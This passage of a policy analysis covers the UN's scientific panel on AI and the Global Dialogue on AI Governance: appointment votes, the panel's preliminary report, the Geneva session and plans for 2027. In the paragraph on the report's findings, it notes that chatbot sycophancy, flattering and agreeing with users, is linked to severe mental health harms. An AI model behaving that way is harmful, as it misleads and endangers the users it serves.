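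The resolution adopted the first part of this plan. Paragraph 1 requires the Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue, and paragraph 5 requires the Dialogue to include that presentation. The resolution left out the second part, so governments have no formal way to use the Dialogue to propose subjects to the Panel. The omission may have been deliberate, since a Panel that took its questions from a political meeting would have been less independent.

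The Compact permitted a link between the panel and the dialogue, but nothing in its text argued for one, and its drafting history was, if anything, an argument against. Supporters could cite the Advisory Body's comparison with climate policy. ECNL and Global Partners Digital mentioned that comparison in their submission and saw merit in coordinating the panel and the dialogue.

States could have restored more than they did, because the Panel must present its report but governments do not have to respond to it. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists one hour for the presentation on the first morning, between the opening ceremony and the ministers' speeches. The Panel had published the report on 1 July, which left governments five days to read it. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij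 argues that the Panel and the Dialogue are most valuable when used together, and wants the Panel's work to guide the consultations and structure of the next session.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026. It had created the Panel without a vote six months earlier, but this time the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote, which can mean opposition but often means only that a delegation was out of the room. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along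 with Russia and China.

The American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technology. She was objecting to the words "within the United Nations" in both clauses of paragraph 56, which the previous American administration had accepted in 2024. Her objection was less convincing when applied to the Panel, which has no power to regulate and may not prescribe policy.

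The vote also exposed a risk in the adopted method of appointment, which is that any state can call for a vote on the next list of members. Under Rev. 1 of the 2025 drafts, a committee would have chosen the members, so a government that disliked the result would have had no list to vote on. However, the adopted method gave the Panel the open support of 117 governments. Mexico and the G77 both regretted that the United States had called for a vote.

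Ukraine's abstention raised the question of whether the Panel would be "Independent". Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who he said managed a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Rev. 2, a negotiating draft, only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, while the final resolution requires it. But disclosure does not disqualify anyone, and states gave no one the job of ruling on disputed cases. The Assembly appointed all 40 people in a single vote, so Ukraine could not reject one name without opposing the rest.

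The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. The resolution contains no such procedures. It also does not provide for governments to approve the Panel's findings, the way they approve the IPCC's summaries. The word "Independent" in the Panel's name had made government approval hard to propose.

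One argument for involving governments more closely is that they may pay more attention to findings they helped shape. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose authority if they fail to balance the two. The AI Panel has more freedom from governments than the IPCC, but governments can ignore its reports more easily because they never agreed to the wording.

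### The Panel's first report

The Panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) gives the report's subtitle as "Evidence-based assessment of opportunities, risks and impacts of AI", which is very close to the wording of paragraph 56(a). These three subjects were broad enough for the Panel to cover seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety.

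Some of the findings concern who controls the technology. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. On safety, the Panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users.

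The Panel's main warning was that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may lose the chance to use it if they wait until it is conclusive. The Panel could issue this warning even though the co-facilitators had removed "early warning" from the Compact's drafts in May 2024, because an assessment of risks can always include a warning. It still has no agreed procedure for issuing an urgent warning between annual reports. It might be able to use a thematic brief, since the resolution lets the Panel decide when it needs one.

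The Compact left open whether the Panel should recommend policies, and the 2025 resolution answered with the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Co-Chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the Panel's work. Bengio came close to making a recommendation in a statement issued with the report, in which he wrote that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Many readers would take that as a reason for caution, but he did not propose a particular law or limit.

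In a July 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues concluded that the preliminary report, though it avoided recommendations, did not establish the Panel's independence. States had promised an independent body without defining "independent", so critics and supporters can apply different tests.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also served as the annual report, at least in the Geneva programme. The next annual report will inform the second Dialogue. In the meantime, the Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different instruments for governing AI work, and by November 2026 it had begun publishing its briefs.

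### Two days in Geneva

Counts of attendance at the first Dialogue vary. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives nearly 170 states, the EU's diplomatic service gives more than 170 countries, and the Co-Chairs' summary gives 163 delegations. Even the lowest figure would mean a large change for the 118 countries that, by the Advisory Body's count, took no part in any of seven earlier agreements on AI. If all 163 delegations came from UN member states, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 must have attended.

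The promise to involve "all relevant stakeholders" was also largely kept. CADE reports that more than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part, along with over 60 ministers. But the programme for the first morning treated the two groups unequally, giving governments a two-hour high-level segment and then stakeholders one hour. This is a reasonable reading of "involving", though stakeholders who had hoped to speak in the same debate as ministers might disagree.

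The presence of stakeholders could affect what the Dialogue discusses, because their priorities differed from those of governments in the consultations before the session. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the others put safety first. Paragraph 56(b) names no subjects, so it does not help to choose between the two. The resolution lists both, and the first Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, gave each its own session.

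Governments also differed on human rights, which the resolution includes among the Dialogue's subjects. The EJIL: Talk! article by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI based on international human rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China did not mention human rights. It concludes that a human rights approach divides countries and sees more hope of agreement on access to AI. The evidence for this division is suggestive but thin, because a short speech can leave out a subject that the government supports, and Uruguay mentioned human rights although it belongs to the G77.

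Tammsaar had wanted the session to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", in the words of a statement released by ITU. San Francisco is where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The actual outcome was the one that the resolution provides for, a summary by the Co-Chairs. They published it on 8 September, and it runs to 18 pages, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

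- AI has great promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it and must weigh its risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

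Few governments would object to any of these. The list is a fair result for a first meeting with no power to negotiate, but a regulator could not use it to decide what to do about a dangerous model. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings discussion held on 23 July. Several participants were fairly positive, and more than one saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract.

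The United States let the resolution pass and voted against the Panel's members in February, but still took part in the Dialogue, all within a year. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. American cooperation matters more than that of most countries because much of the computing power and many of the leading companies are American, and the Panel depends on what those companies choose to share.

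China supports both bodies and has asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The Compact does not rule this out, since paragraph 56 does not make the Dialogue the only forum for AI governance and, under paragraph 55, UN work is meant to complement other efforts. But governments with few officials will have to choose which meetings to attend.

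### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its Co-Chairs. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported the South Korean appointment. Paragraph 56(b) left open whether "initiate" meant starting a series or holding a single meeting, and states have now clearly chosen a series.

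The new Co-Chairs have a harder task than the first pair. Paragraph 8 of the resolution requires them to hold consultations among states to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, whereas the Compact had not asked for any outcome. Some negotiators in 2025 wanted much more. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that drafts had provided first for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance and then for a negotiated declaration. The final wording leaves the form open, so a short list of agreed subjects would be enough.

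Stakeholders can contribute to these consultations, but states alone will agree on the result. Governments will find agreement difficult because, according to the first Co-Chairs, views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

The common understandings will inform the Assembly's review of the Compact in September 2027. Rev. 2 of the 2025 drafts provided that the Assembly "shall" review both bodies then, but under the adopted text the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether their terms of reference continue. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

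Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session, while the Panel had one for three years. The resolution's text supports a longer mandate for the Dialogue. States decided to hold it "annually", without an end date, and wrote that it would "initially" accompany the events they named for 2026 and 2027. But they named no event for 2028, so someone will have to choose one. The Panel's members serve until 11 February 2029. After that, Guterres's successor as Secretary-General will have to submit a new list, and the Assembly will have to appoint members again. The United States could call for another vote, but it would need far more support than it had in February 2026 to stop either body.
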